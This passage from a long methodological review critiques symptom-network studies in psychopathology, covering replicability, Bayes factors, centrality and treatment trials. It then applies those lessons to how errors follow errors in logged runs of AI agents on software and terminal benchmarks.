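Fried, van Borkulo and Epskamp (2020), in *On the Importance of Estimating Parameter Uncertainty in Network Psychometrics*, replied that estimates from two samples nearly always differ, and that a test should show whether they differ by more than chance. A rough calculation supports them. With about 400 people, the estimate of a true partial correlation of 0.1 will fall between 0 and 0.2 in 95% of samples and reach statistical significance in about half. A second sample would therefore miss such an edge about half the time, even if the true correlation were the same.

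They also blamed the type of correlation that Forbes and colleagues had used. A polychoric correlation treats each answer on a rating scale as a slice of a hidden bell curve. This works badly when few people choose the higher answers, and in these data the average answer was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. Spearman correlations, which use only the rank order of the answers, gave more stable networks:

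| Between the two weeks | Polychoric | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Edges that recurred with the same sign | 55 of 78 (71%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Edges that changed sign | 4 of 78 (5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Missing edges that stayed missing | 23 of 42 (55%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Edges between depression and anxiety that recurred with the same sign | 23 of 41 (56%) | 23 of 34 (68%) |

Fried and colleagues admit that nobody knew how many edges should recur when two samples come from the same true network, so it is hard to judge whether 81% is good. If the second week's edges had been placed at random, roughly 65% of the first week's edges would still have recurred, because about 65% of all possible edges were present in the second week. The 81% is a real but modest improvement over chance. The polychoric networks did worse, with 76% of edges recurring even if we include those that changed sign. The edges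 between depression and anxiety, on which the idea of bridge symptoms depends, were among the least dependable with either method.

In their reply, Fried and colleagues note that earlier simulations had checked the comparison test only on continuous scores from separate groups of people, not on rating-scale answers from the same people measured twice. The test's power to detect a difference in these data was therefore unknown. They used this to rebut the claim that the test should have found the differences, but it also weakens their own case, because the test's failure to find a difference is then weak evidence that the two networks were the same.

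By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Fried and colleagues conceded that the ranking of symptoms by centrality in the two-week data was too unstable to interpret, with a stability score of 0.13, below the recommended minimum. They also accepted recent findings that, when the true network is dense, the usual penalised methods produce more false edges than researchers had thought, and suggested that unpenalised methods may sometimes be better.

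Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *On Unreplicable Inferences in Psychopathology Symptom Networks*, conceded less. They accepted that holding other symptoms fixed can in principle make estimates more reliable, but saw no sign of it in these data. They also denied having made a general claim about all symptom networks. They noted that everybody agreed that the estimates in all of these applied examples were unreliable. Fried's side doesn't count a change that might be due to chance as a failure to replicate, while Forbes's side sees a problem whenever a researcher draws different conclusions from the first and second samples, whatever the test result.

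These positions address different questions. The tests are the right tool for finding out whether soldiers and refugees have different networks. But when choosing which edge to break, instability matters even if sampling error explains it, because an edge that appears in some samples and not others by chance is the wrong one to pick.

### How much evidence one edge has

Counting edges that recur requires a second sample. A Bayes factor measures the evidence for an edge within a single sample:

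BF₁₀ = P(data | edge) / P(data | no edge)

If an edge has a 50% prior probability, a Bayes factor of 3 raises it to 75%, and a factor of 10 raises it to 91%. A factor of 1/10 is as strong evidence against the edge as a factor of 10 is for it. A factor near 1 means the data are inconclusive. A missing edge in a penalised network doesn't show whether the data are inconclusive or support the edge's absence.

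For a partial correlation r estimated from n people, a rough approximation is

BF₁₀ ≈ (1 − r²)^(−n/2) / √n

With an estimate of 0.1, the Bayes factor is 0.37 for 400 people, 4.8 for 1,000 and 48 for 1,500. At 400 people, the edge would be just significant on a conventional test, although the Bayes factor is slight evidence against it.

*Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (Huth, Haslbeck and colleagues, 2026) used a more exact method to calculate Bayes factors for the edges of 293 networks (294 in the preprint) from 126 published papers. The evidence was inconclusive for a third of the edges, with a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3. It was weak for about half, with a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 or between 1/10 and 1/3. Fewer than 20% of the edges had strong evidence for their presence or absence.

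Huth and colleagues stress that this is a reason to be careful with individual edges, not evidence that the published results are wrong. It also partly explains the earlier dispute, because when most edges rest on weak evidence, many will appear in one sample and not in another even if the populations don't differ.

Larger samples helped. According to the preprint, networks with more than 70 observations per possible edge had enough evidence to settle more than half of their edges. A network of 16 symptoms has 120 possible edges, so it would need more than 8,400 people to pass that threshold. The two-week study had 403, and the largest trauma sample had 956. Boschloo and colleagues' network of 120 symptoms, from almost 35,000 Americans, has fewer than five people per possible edge, while Cramer and colleagues' simulation of depression, with 14 symptoms and 8,973 twins, has about 99. The threshold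 describes a pattern in published networks, though, and strong edges need fewer people than weak ones.

Using fewer nodes also helps, and this partly depends on how the study is designed. *Network psychometrics in practice* (Chambon, Dalege and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to justify using a network first, then choose the variables, then the type of data, revisiting these decisions as needed. It recommends dropping redundant variables, since the number and type of variables determine how large a sample the study needs. It also recommends planning for problems such as skewed answers, skipped questions and samples selected by a cutoff score, and using experiments to study causal links. The guidance is for researchers who have already decided to use a network and want to head off criticism, so it isn't a neutral assessment of the method, but most of its warnings match what went wrong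 in the studies above.

### What a network of agent failures would need

None of these studies looked at agents, so this estimate is inferred from the psychiatric results. A network of 14 failure types has 91 possible edges, so at 70 runs per edge it would need about 6,400 runs. The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated would be enough for a network of only two failure types, which has one edge.

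Running an agent 6,400 times is feasible, but the runs would provide less information than 6,400 independent observations. On TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks, the agent would attempt each task about 36 times, and attempts at the same task share any confusing web page or badly worded instruction. Rare failures also seldom occur together. If two unrelated failure types each occur in 5% of runs, both will occur in about 16 of the 6,400 runs, and in only two or three runs out of 1,000, so an estimate of the link between them would depend on a handful of cases.

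Annotators also have to label the failures, and noisy labels distort the network just as noisy interviews do. If annotators often miss the false beliefs that connect skipped checks to invalid actions, the network will show a direct edge between the two, and an engineer might spend a month trying to block a link that doesn't exist. Collecting more runs won't remove this edge, so agreement between annotators matters as much as the number of runs.

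The skipped-question problem may be worse for agents than for patients. An agent that gives up at step 5 can't forget an instruction at step 60. If the log shows "no" for every failure that had no chance to occur, all the failures typical of late steps will appear linked, because only long runs reach those steps. The remedy is to record "not applicable" instead and to estimate each edge only from runs in which both failures were possible. In the survey example, this removes the apparent link. Among the 200 people who answered the question about tiredness, 30% of the bad sleepers were tired, and so were 30% of the others.

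It may work less well for agents, because earlier errors can affect which runs reach the later stage. If most runs in which the agent skips a check or guesses an address never reach the tests, the runs that do are a selected group, and this selection can create or hide an association.

Combining logs from several models or harnesses provides more runs, but it can produce false edges if the analysis ignores differences between them. In simulations by Epskamp and colleagues, methods that combined datasets without accounting for their differences sometimes included more than half of the edges that should have been absent, when the intended rate was 5%. They recommend at least 16 datasets for the version of their method that allows for such differences. For agents, that could mean separate sets of runs from 16 combinations of model and harness.

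A team could test its network by splitting the runs at random and comparing the halves, as both sides did with the surveys. This would test only for sampling error, because both halves would contain the same tasks and annotators' habits. A harder test would be to estimate the network on one set of tasks and check it on another, with different annotators. But an edge that exists only because one failure type can't occur without the other would pass that test too.

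## Whether treating a central symptom helps the rest

Even with a network they trusted, therapists would still have to decide which symptom to treat first. The usual guide is centrality, and the most common measure of it is strength, the sum of the absolute weights of a symptom's edges:

strength of i = Σ_j |w_ij|

*What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?* (Bringmann, Elmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a node with four edges of 0.27, 0.45, 0.16 and 0.11, which add up to a strength of 0.99. A variant called expected influence keeps the minus signs, so negative edges lower the score.

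A symptom with strong links may affect many others, so treating it might relieve those too and perhaps make the whole network collapse. In *The Differential Role of Central and Bridge Symptoms in Deactivating Psychopathological Networks*, Castro, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) note that papers commonly end by proposing their most central symptoms as treatment targets, although few studies had tested the idea.

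### A pure effect can look like a cause

In the earlier example, the correlation is 0.6 between insomnia and fatigue, 0.6 between fatigue and poor concentration, and 0.36 between insomnia and poor concentration. Suppose insomnia causes fatigue and fatigue causes poor concentration. The partial correlations are 0.51 for each of these two causal links and zero between insomnia and poor concentration. If a therapist lowers insomnia by one standard deviation, fatigue falls by 0.6 standard deviations and poor concentration by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

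| Symptom treated | Strength | Total improvement in the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Fatigue | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| Poor concentration | 0.51 | 0 |

Treating insomnia helps the other symptoms most, followed by treating fatigue, the most central symptom. Treating poor concentration doesn't help the others, even though it has the same strength as insomnia.

The most central symptom in a network can be one that affects no other symptom. In the earlier example, insomnia and worry each cause fatigue, which has no effect on either. Yet if both coefficients are 0.6, fatigue has a strength of 1.50, and its two causes have 1.31 each. On expected influence, fatigue still scores 1.50, but its causes score only 0.19 each because the edge between them is negative. Haslbeck and Fried conclude that the most central node is likely to be the one that its neighbours determine most, whereas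 a therapist wants to know which symptom most affects the others.

In *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, Dablander and Hinne (2019) generated random causal networks of 10 to 50 nodes, with arrows that formed no loops. They simulated 5,000 observations from each, estimated the usual undirected network, and compared each node's centrality with its true causal effect. The rank correlations averaged between 0.3 and 0.5 but fell below zero in large, dense networks. In most settings, the most central node was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to have the largest causal effect.

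The exception was eigenvector centrality, which counts links to central nodes more heavily. It tracked causal influence well, especially in dense networks. But this advantage depended on most of the simulated effects being positive, an assumption Dablander and Hinne consider realistic.

A defender of the network theory can fairly object that the simulation left out loops, which the theory relies on. If every link works equally well in both directions, as in the example with three failure types, a node's strength does measure its direct influence. So the usefulness of strength depends on how many links are reciprocal, which an undirected network can't show.

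Bringmann and colleagues object more generally that researchers developed these measures for social networks, where a child who plays with many others has a high degree (the number of edges). Two other popular measures, closeness and betweenness, count shortest paths. Using them for symptoms assumes that something travels between symptoms by the shortest route, and nobody has shown that insomnia affects mood this way. Bringmann and colleagues suggest designing measures for symptoms, using measures of importance from the underlying statistical models, or giving up on centrality.

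### Switching symptoms off in a simulation

Castro and colleagues simulated treatment on 51 published networks by deleting symptoms one at a time, starting with the most central, starting with those that best bridged different clusters, or in random order. Deleting by degree, by strength or by one of the two bridge measures broke the networks into more separate pieces than random deletion did. Random deletion, however, lengthened the paths between symptoms more, and it halved the number of links after removing 19% of the symptoms, while the targeted orders had to remove 24% to 30%.

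The 19% figure looks too low. Deleting a random fraction f of the symptoms leaves about (1 − f)² of the links, so halving the links should require deleting about 29% of the symptoms. Either the software measured something other than the number of links, or its random deletions weren't uniform. If the true figure is 29%, removing symptoms by degree took fewer deletions than removing them at random, and the study supports the importance of centrality somewhat more than its conclusion suggests.

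More seriously, the simulation assumes the network it would need to test. Deleting poor concentration from the chain removes an edge, which the simulation counts as progress, even though treating poor concentration in that example helps no other symptom. A latent-cause theorist can dismiss the whole exercise, since deleting a node from a diagram of correlations does not show how treating that symptom would affect a patient.

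Later simulations share this problem. *Centrality measures in psychological networks* (2024) looks for the measures that best identify treatment targets, and it assumes, as network theory does, that active symptoms activate others. In *Module control of network analysis in psychopathology*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated a network of 37 questionnaire items from 2,773 Chinese students. They assumed that a treated item controls all its neighbours, and looked for the smallest sets of items that could control the entire network. Sleep items appeared to control depression items much more than depression items controlled sleep items (0.44 against 0.04).

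But the edges in that network have no direction. The asymmetry comes from the sizes of the clusters and the positions of the controlling items, so it isn't evidence that sleep problems cause depression. The item that ranked first for control was the one about suicidal thoughts, which lay outside the main body of the network. An item with no neighbours must belong to every controlling set, because no other item can control it. Such an item would be a poor target for a treatment meant to help the other symptoms.

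### Differences between people and changes within one

Treatment has to work within a person, whereas most symptom networks come from surveys that question each person once. To see how the two can differ, write a score as the person's usual level plus that day's deviation from it:

x = μ + d

If the deviations are unrelated to the usual levels, the covariance between two symptoms in the survey is

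cov(x_j, x_k) = cov(μ_j, μ_k) + cov(d_j, d_k)

Suppose insomnia and worry both have a variance of 1. People who usually sleep badly also usually worry more, perhaps because they have stressful jobs, and this contributes 0.4 to the covariance. On days when somebody sleeps worse than usual, they worry slightly less, which contributes −0.1. The correlation in the survey is therefore 0.3, and the network gains a positive edge even though the day-to-day relationship within each person is negative.

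Spiller, Levi and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks*, cite a comparison in which researchers averaged repeated measurements into one score per person. The centrality of symptoms in the resulting network didn't correlate with their centrality in the network over time.

Repeated measurement can add direction. If a patient answers the same questions every day, researchers can estimate how well each symptom predicts the others a day later:

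d_k(t) = Σ_j B_kj d_j(t−1) + noise

The out-strength of symptom j is the sum of |B_kj| over the other symptoms k, and its in-strength is the sum of |B_jk|. In the chain, insomnia would have only out-strength and poor concentration only in-strength, so the two would no longer be tied in centrality.

Estimating arrows from repeated measurements works only if the time between measurements matches how quickly one symptom affects another. Fatigue may impair concentration within the hour, which daily questions would miss. An unrecorded cause can also produce an arrow between symptoms that don't affect each other. For example, a stressful week might disturb sleep on Monday and concentration on Tuesday. A latent-cause theorist could explain any arrow estimated from such data in the same way. Even a correct network of daily fluctuations might not predict the result of therapy, which tries to change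 a person's usual level of symptoms.

### What changes during therapy

Donald Robinaugh and colleagues devised a test that uses real patients. For each symptom, researchers measure how strongly its change between two assessments is associated with the change in all the others. If central symptoms drive the rest, this association should be strongest for them. Robinaugh's group found this pattern in 195 bereaved people. The correlation between a symptom's strength, a measure of centrality, and this association was 0.66, but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.18 to 0.89.

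Spiller and colleagues repeated the test with 710 Israeli veterans who had completed treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. They used a clinician's interview and a questionnaire, each covering 17 symptoms. The correlations with the association were:

| Property of the symptom before treatment | Interview | Questionnaire | Interview, without amnesia | Questionnaire, without amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
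| Strength | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Expected influence | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Average severity | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Amnesia for parts of the trauma is known to be unusual among these symptoms, and expected influence predicted little without it. Average severity, which doesn't require a network, predicted better throughout. This may be because a symptom that most patients rate as zero has no room to improve, so its change can't correlate with anything. A study of social anxiety by Thomas Rodebaugh and colleagues had similarly found that counting how often patients report a symptom worked at least as well as centrality.

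With 17 symptoms there are only 17 data points, so Spiller and colleagues can't exclude a moderate role for strength. But a positive result wouldn't have settled much either, because a latent cause would produce one too. If a single cause produces four symptoms, with a loading of 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the others, the first has a strength of 0.88 in the estimated network and the others have 0.49 each. As the latent cause changed, changes in the first symptom would also track changes in the rest most closely, although treating that symptom alone would help none of them. Hallquist, Wright and Molenaar (2021), in *Problems with centrality measures in psychopathology symptom networks*, argue from the latent-cause side of the debate that network analysis still needs the older theory of measurement.

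The largest recent study of how symptom networks change in therapy has other difficulties. Wen, Velten and colleagues (2026), in *Network changes in psychopathological symptoms following cognitive behavioral therapy*, used records of 2,392 patients with social anxiety disorder from 29 German university clinics. Of the 543 patients with complete data from before and after treatment, 277 no longer met the criteria for the disorder afterwards and 266 still did. Before treatment, feelings of worthlessness and inferiority were the most central of 53 symptoms in both groups. After treatment, these feelings were much less central among the patients who recovered, and the most central symptoms in that group were hopelessness about the future and temper outbursts.

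These rankings are too unstable to use. The stability coefficient is the largest share of patients that researchers can drop without changing the ranking much, and Spiller and colleagues treat values above 0.5 as stable. Here it was 0.36 before treatment. After treatment it was 0.05 for the recovered patients and 0.00 for the others. Wen and colleagues call the results for individual symptoms exploratory. With 53 symptoms there are 1,378 possible edges, or about five for every patient in each group. Huth and colleagues' survey of published networks suggests that researchers instead need dozens of patients per edge.

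Wen and colleagues also report that the network's structure changed significantly only in patients who recovered. However, the largest change in any edge was 0.30 in both groups, with a p-value of 0.012 in patients who recovered and 0.203 in those who didn't. They didn't test whether the two groups changed by different amounts, so the result is weak evidence that recovery involves a reorganised network.

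The total strength of all the edges rose in both groups, from 4.73 to 25.18 in recovered patients and from 2.60 to 24.53 in the rest. This conflicts with the expectation that therapy weakens the connections between symptoms, but Wen and colleagues rightly don't interpret it as worse illness, since the total depends on the estimation method and on how much the answers vary. Average symptom severity fell by 45% in patients who recovered and 35% in the others. A latent-cause theorist would emphasize this broad fall, which we would expect if therapy had reduced a common cause. But it would also happen if about 40 sessions of therapy had treated many symptoms separately, and we can't tell which explanation is right because the study had no control group.

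### Treating insomnia in 3,755 students

A better test is to treat one symptom in a randomly chosen half of a group and see whether the other symptoms change compared with the untreated half. Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues did this at 26 British universities in *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)* (2017). They assigned 1,891 students with insomnia to an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy for sleep, with six sessions of about 20 minutes, and 1,864 to their usual care. They mainly wanted to know whether better sleep would reduce paranoia and hallucinations, which occur in mild forms in the general population.

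After ten weeks, the treated students were better off on nearly everything the team measured:

| Problem | Improvement over usual care (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Insomnia | 1.11 |
| Depression | 0.48 |
| Anxiety | 0.33 |
| Hallucinations | 0.24 |
| Paranoia | 0.19 |

The benefits were still there at week 22. Some of the improvement in depression is better sleep counted twice, because one of the nine questions on the depression scale asks about sleep, but this problem doesn't apply to the improvement in paranoia.

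Freeman and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect passed through sleep. Treatment lowered the paranoia score by 2.27 points. Adjusting for sleep at week 10 reduced this effect to 0.97 points, so sleep statistically accounted for the other 1.31 points, or 58%. For hallucinations the share was 39%. Sleep and paranoia at week 10 were measured together, so either could have changed first. The team therefore also used sleep at week 3, which accounted for 30% of the effect on paranoia at week 10 and 21% of the effect on hallucinations.

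In the opposite direction, paranoia at week 3 accounted for only 3.8% of the effect on sleep at week 10. Freeman and colleagues take this as support for their causal order, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because by week 3 treatment had improved sleep by 0.61 standard deviations and paranoia by only 0.15, which left little change in paranoia that could affect later sleep. The published figures imply that an early change of one standard deviation in sleep went with a later change of roughly 0.09 in paranoia, while the same early change in paranoia went with a later change of roughly 0.27 in sleep. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the trial admitted only poor sleepers, whose sleep scores varied less at the start. Still, the results fit sleep and paranoia affecting each other at least as well as they fit a one-way effect.

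Dropout is the most obvious weakness. At week 10, 39% of the treated students answered the questions, compared with 61% of the others. Only 18% of the treated group reached the sixth session. The main results held in several checks, including one that assumed the missing treated students were two points worse on insomnia and paranoia. All the outcomes were self-reported, and most students had only mild psychotic experiences.

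If symptoms have no effect on each other, as the strict latent-cause view holds, the therapy must have reduced paranoia by acting on the common cause. This is possible, since the course taught relaxation, mindfulness and ways to question unrealistic beliefs about sleep, any of which might reduce general distress. The mediation analysis can't exclude this explanation, because random assignment determined who got the course but not whose sleep improved. A fall in general distress could therefore have produced both better sleep and less paranoia. The large effect on insomnia would then be the sum of this general benefit and a direct effect on sleep.

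Mania is harder to explain this way. Its symptoms increased slightly, and the treated students had twice the odds of scoring above the cutoff for a manic episode. Reducing a cause that raises every symptom should have lowered mania too. Freeman and colleagues suggest that the scale may have partly measured well-being, since it asks about cheerfulness and self-confidence. If so, the increase would not be hard to explain. A better test would compare the treatment with a course that has the same relaxation and mindfulness exercises but leaves out the parts specific to sleep.

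The trial is good evidence that treating one problem can relieve others, and a link from sleep to paranoia is the simplest explanation. But the link is weak. Even if the whole benefit came through sleep, improving sleep by one standard deviation reduced paranoia by only about 0.17 standard deviations, far less than if treating one symptom resolved the rest. The trial also didn't test centrality, because the researchers chose insomnia for its known association with psychotic experiences and didn't treat a less central symptom in a second group for comparison.

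Evidence from people with more serious illness is more limited. *Sleep and schizophrenia*, a 2020 review, found six studies from the previous five years that treated insomnia and one that treated nightmares. Most were in patients with persistent psychotic symptoms, but the review judged the student trial the most robust. An earlier trial by Freeman and colleagues greatly reduced insomnia in such patients, but with 50 participants it was too small to show how treatment affected their delusions and hallucinations.

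### Choosing targets from a patient's own network

As of 2020, according to Spiller and colleagues, nobody had compared treating central symptoms with treating less central ones. Lavefjord, Sundström and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the utility of process-focused data driven psychological networks*, designed a single-case experiment to do this in chronic pain. They estimated an individual network from repeated daily-life measurements and compared treatment aimed at its most central node with treatment aimed at its least central one. The nodes were broad processes, such as lack of openness and lack of awareness, together with how much the pain interfered with life. This is the right comparison, but with so few nodes the most and least central may not differ much, and the first treatment's effects can last into the second.

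Work on eating disorders has gone further towards clinical use. *Using network analysis to personalize treatment* (2025) is a proof of concept with three patients who had both a restrictive eating disorder and suicidal thoughts. It reports that network-based treatment reduced dietary restriction and body dissatisfaction in earlier pilot studies, and notes that these pilots mostly used techniques from established therapies. The pilot patients might therefore have improved just as much if a therapist had picked the targets without a network.

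Randomised trials against the standard therapy are under way. One, according to a registration reproduced by Tundra Space, is designed to test treatment of the most central symptoms in each patient's own network. It has a planned 320 participants and is due to finish in February 2029. If the personalised treatment works better, a latent-cause theorist could still argue that central symptoms are just the best indicators of the common cause, or that any treatment fitted to the individual would have worked better. To rule out the second explanation, the trial would need a group whose treatment was equally personalised but aimed at the least central symptoms. The first explanation would be harder to defend if treating a central symptom relieved the others only after that symptom had improved, and did not relieve the others in patients whose central symptom stayed the same.

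## What recorded runs show about errors that follow errors

An agent's log contains every step the agent took, whereas trial participants answer questions only every few weeks. Researchers can therefore use logs to count how often one error follows another. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* for agents that repair software and agents that work in a terminal.

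### How the steps got their labels

The team studied 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 came from TerminalBench, where agents work in a Linux command line (the team calls this computer use), 565 from SWE-bench, where they fix real software, and 102 from BixBench, where they analyse biological data. Runs averaged about 30 steps in TerminalBench and SWE-bench, and 10 in BixBench.

A step had to meet three conditions to count as an error. The agent had to commit to something rather than just read a file. The decision had to be wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task.

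Two people independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on where the first one was (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures don't cover the labels for later steps, which the team took from existing collections of runs, including *CodeTracer* (2026), then checked and standardised. The science runs have a label only for the first error, so the counts of errors that follow errors leave them out.

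Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each run with its labels, assigned each of the 6,967 errors to one of 88 categories in 10 families, and judged whether the error was new or a consequence of an earlier one. A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed reasonably well on the family (0.66) and on whether the error was new (0.64), but poorly on the category (0.30). Rahman and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from single categories. A failure network with the 78 observed categories as nodes would also be impractical, because it would have 3,003 possible edges and need about 210,000 runs at 70 runs per edge.

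### The jump after a wrong step

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Runs with an error that still solved the task | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs with no labelled error | 50% | 43% |

A wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread, and the judges' labels support this. By the figures for each family, about 45% of all errors were fresh and 55% inherited. Reasoning errors, such as false assumptions, were fresh 69% of the time, compared with 35% for errors in carrying out actions, such as invalid commands. The share of fresh errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

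The network view predicts this, but the evidence is partly circular. A judge labels an error inherited after deciding, from reading the run, that an earlier error caused it, and nobody re-ran the agent to check. Part of the fall from 58% to 39% is also automatic, because the first error in a run has no earlier error to inherit from, and first errors tend to come early in computer use, which supplied most of the errors.

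The 40.4% and 58.1% figures don't depend on the judges, but they may include the same mistake several times. An agent that spends three steps editing the wrong file has arguably made one bad decision, yet each step can meet the definition of an error. Such repeats are not enough to support the network view, in which one type of failure leads to another.

Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made an error. Noticing the error made almost no difference. In software engineering, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed the error. In computer use, they recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed it and 16% when they hadn't. These figures differ slightly from the table because they come from a separate analysis. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the domains to feedback, since a failing test can expose an error that the agent missed. Harder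 tasks in computer use could also explain some of the gap.

In 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, the annotators found no single decisive mistake. The count treats every step in these runs as correct. If the runs contained small errors that the definition excludes, the 3.0% and 5.3% figures are too low and the jump is too large.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found far more turning points on much the same tasks. In *Failure as a Process*, they studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, with several of the same models, and marked a decisive error in every one. Two people checked each run and agreed closely (kappas between 0.78 and 0.94), but both started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably brought their answers closer together. Zhao's team looked back from the failure for the error that determined it, whereas Rahman's annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at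 the time. Good agreement within one team therefore doesn't mean that another team would find the same errors.

### The same jump without any spreading

Suppose, as in the comparison with the urn, that errors have no effect on each other and each run has a constant error rate drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution. Then

P(wrong after a correct step) = a / (a + b + 1)

P(wrong after a wrong step) = (a + 1) / (a + b + 1)

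Setting these to 0.030 and 0.404 and subtracting gives 1 / (a + b + 1) = 0.374, so a = 0.030 / 0.374 = 0.080 and b = 1.594. A hidden error rate that varies as Beta(0.080, 1.594) therefore reproduces the whole jump in software engineering without any reinforcement. For computer use, Beta(0.100, 0.794) does the same.

Nobody has fitted this illustration to the runs. In it, about 61% of runs have an error rate below 0.1%, and about 8% have one above 20%. An error only shows that the run is probably one with a high error rate.

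The illustration overestimates the share of runs without errors. Of the 565 software runs, 306 (54%) had no labelled error, whereas Beta(0.080, 1.594) predicts 77% for runs of 30 steps. If instead all runs were alike and each error raised the risk at the next step to 40.4%, the share would be 0.97³⁰ = 40%, or somewhat more allowing for differences in length. The observed share lies between these two predictions.

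Other fixed error rates pass the check, so the truth need not be a mixture. Suppose the error rate is 1.8% in 95% of runs and 62% in the other 5%. A step is then wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one, and 55% of 30-step runs have no error. The number of error-free runs therefore rules out only one shape for the distribution of hidden rates.

The order of errors is more useful. If each run has a fixed rate, an error is just as informative about the tenth step after it as about the next one. If an error only raises the risk at the following step, its effect soon fades:

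| Steps after an error | Chance of an error with a fixed rate per run | Chance if errors affect only the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 40.4% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 40.4% | 5.5% |

Rahman and colleagues have released step labels for 1,423 of their runs, so anyone could measure the real figures. If the rate stayed near 40%, that would be strong evidence for fixed differences between runs. A falling rate would be evidence against fixed differences, although a hidden state that comes and goes could also make the rate fall.

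### Repeated attempts at one task

The software and terminal runs pool five models, several harnesses and many tasks, so they may differ in many fixed ways. Researchers can remove most of these differences by comparing repeated runs of one task by one model. Such runs start with the same context and at first differ only by chance in the model's choice of words. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring how consistent these runs are in whether they succeed and in the actions they take.

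*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for programs that predict whether an agent will fail. The usual score for such a program is the AUROC, the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

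In their example, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A program that predicts failure using only each task's known failure rate scores 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it assigns every attempt the same risk. In 80,036 runs by three Llama models, a program of this kind scored 0.945. Published predictors that use the agent's behavior during the run typically score between 0.85 and 0.94.

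Among runs of the same task by the same model, early behaviour was a weak predictor of the outcome. For the Llama models, a predictor given the first two turns scored 0.517, and one given the first ten scored 0.599. For Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model, scores stayed at about 0.5 even after 20 turns. Failures were generally easier to predict in weaker models.

The team also used a simple linear predictor to try to predict the outcome from the internal activations of two open models during the first ten turns. Its average score was 0.51 for both models. For one of them, the data rule out scores of about 0.55 or more. If runs entered a careless or careful state early on that settled the outcome, the predictor should have scored higher, unless this kind of predictor can't detect that state.

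These results make fixed differences between tasks a serious explanation for the jump, but they are weaker evidence against cascades. The predictors used features such as message length, repetition and error messages, not whether a step was wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error came at a median of step 7, but its first visible sign appeared only at around step 16. An early predictor would therefore have little chance of detecting a cascade that starts with a silent error. To test the jump itself, researchers would have to label the steps in repeated runs and calculate the two error rates separately for each task and model.

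### Straying from the usual tools

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) comes closest to that calculation, but it uses unusual tool calls instead of errors. In the Toolathlon benchmark, 22 models attempted each of 108 tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the model being studied. These tools make up the task's "canonical path", and a call to any other tool is a deviation.

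In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Within these, successful runs kept closer to the listed tools than failed runs did, by an average of 0.060 on a scale where 1 means using exactly those tools. After a deviation, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be a deviation too, compared with an average rate of 18.1%.

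The second result is more useful here because the calculation gives every run its own baseline, so a constant tendency to stray, like the fixed error rates above, can't produce it. But a deviation isn't necessarily an error. An agent with a good reason to search the web will probably make several searches in a row. The rise was also nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed runs (24.7), so most of this persistence seems harmless.

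Lee goes further and claims that straying from the path causes failure. Lee argues that the model and the task are the same, so only random sampling separates a success from a failure. That is true, but sampling affects more than the tool calls. If a model misreads the instructions in one run, the misreading could lead to both odd tool calls and failure. Lee concedes that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both the straying and the failure, and proposes an experiment that would push some runs back onto the path.

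Failure could also lower the score. The gap between successful and failed runs was indistinguishable from zero through the first half of the run, barely significant at three quarters, and clear only at the end. Lee reads this as gradual drift, but a run that is going badly may never reach the step that needs the last tool on the list, such as the one that writes the final file, and would then score lower.

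Lee rejects the idea that one early wrong turn decides the outcome, partly because runs that strayed early already had lower scores before they strayed. Those lower scores may be an artefact of timing. Before its first deviation, a run has used only listed tools, so its score depends only on how many of them it has used so far, and a run that strays early has had less time to use them. Lee's own example looks a lot like a wrong turn. Two runs by the model GLM-4.6 called the same tools for five steps. One finished at the sixth, while the other fetched a web page with a different tool, made 32 more deviations and never wrote the file.

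### When errors enter

If early errors cause later ones, failures should start early, and several studies report that they do. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs, 88 of them from one of their two collections. In those 88, the error that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the decisive error came at step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps.

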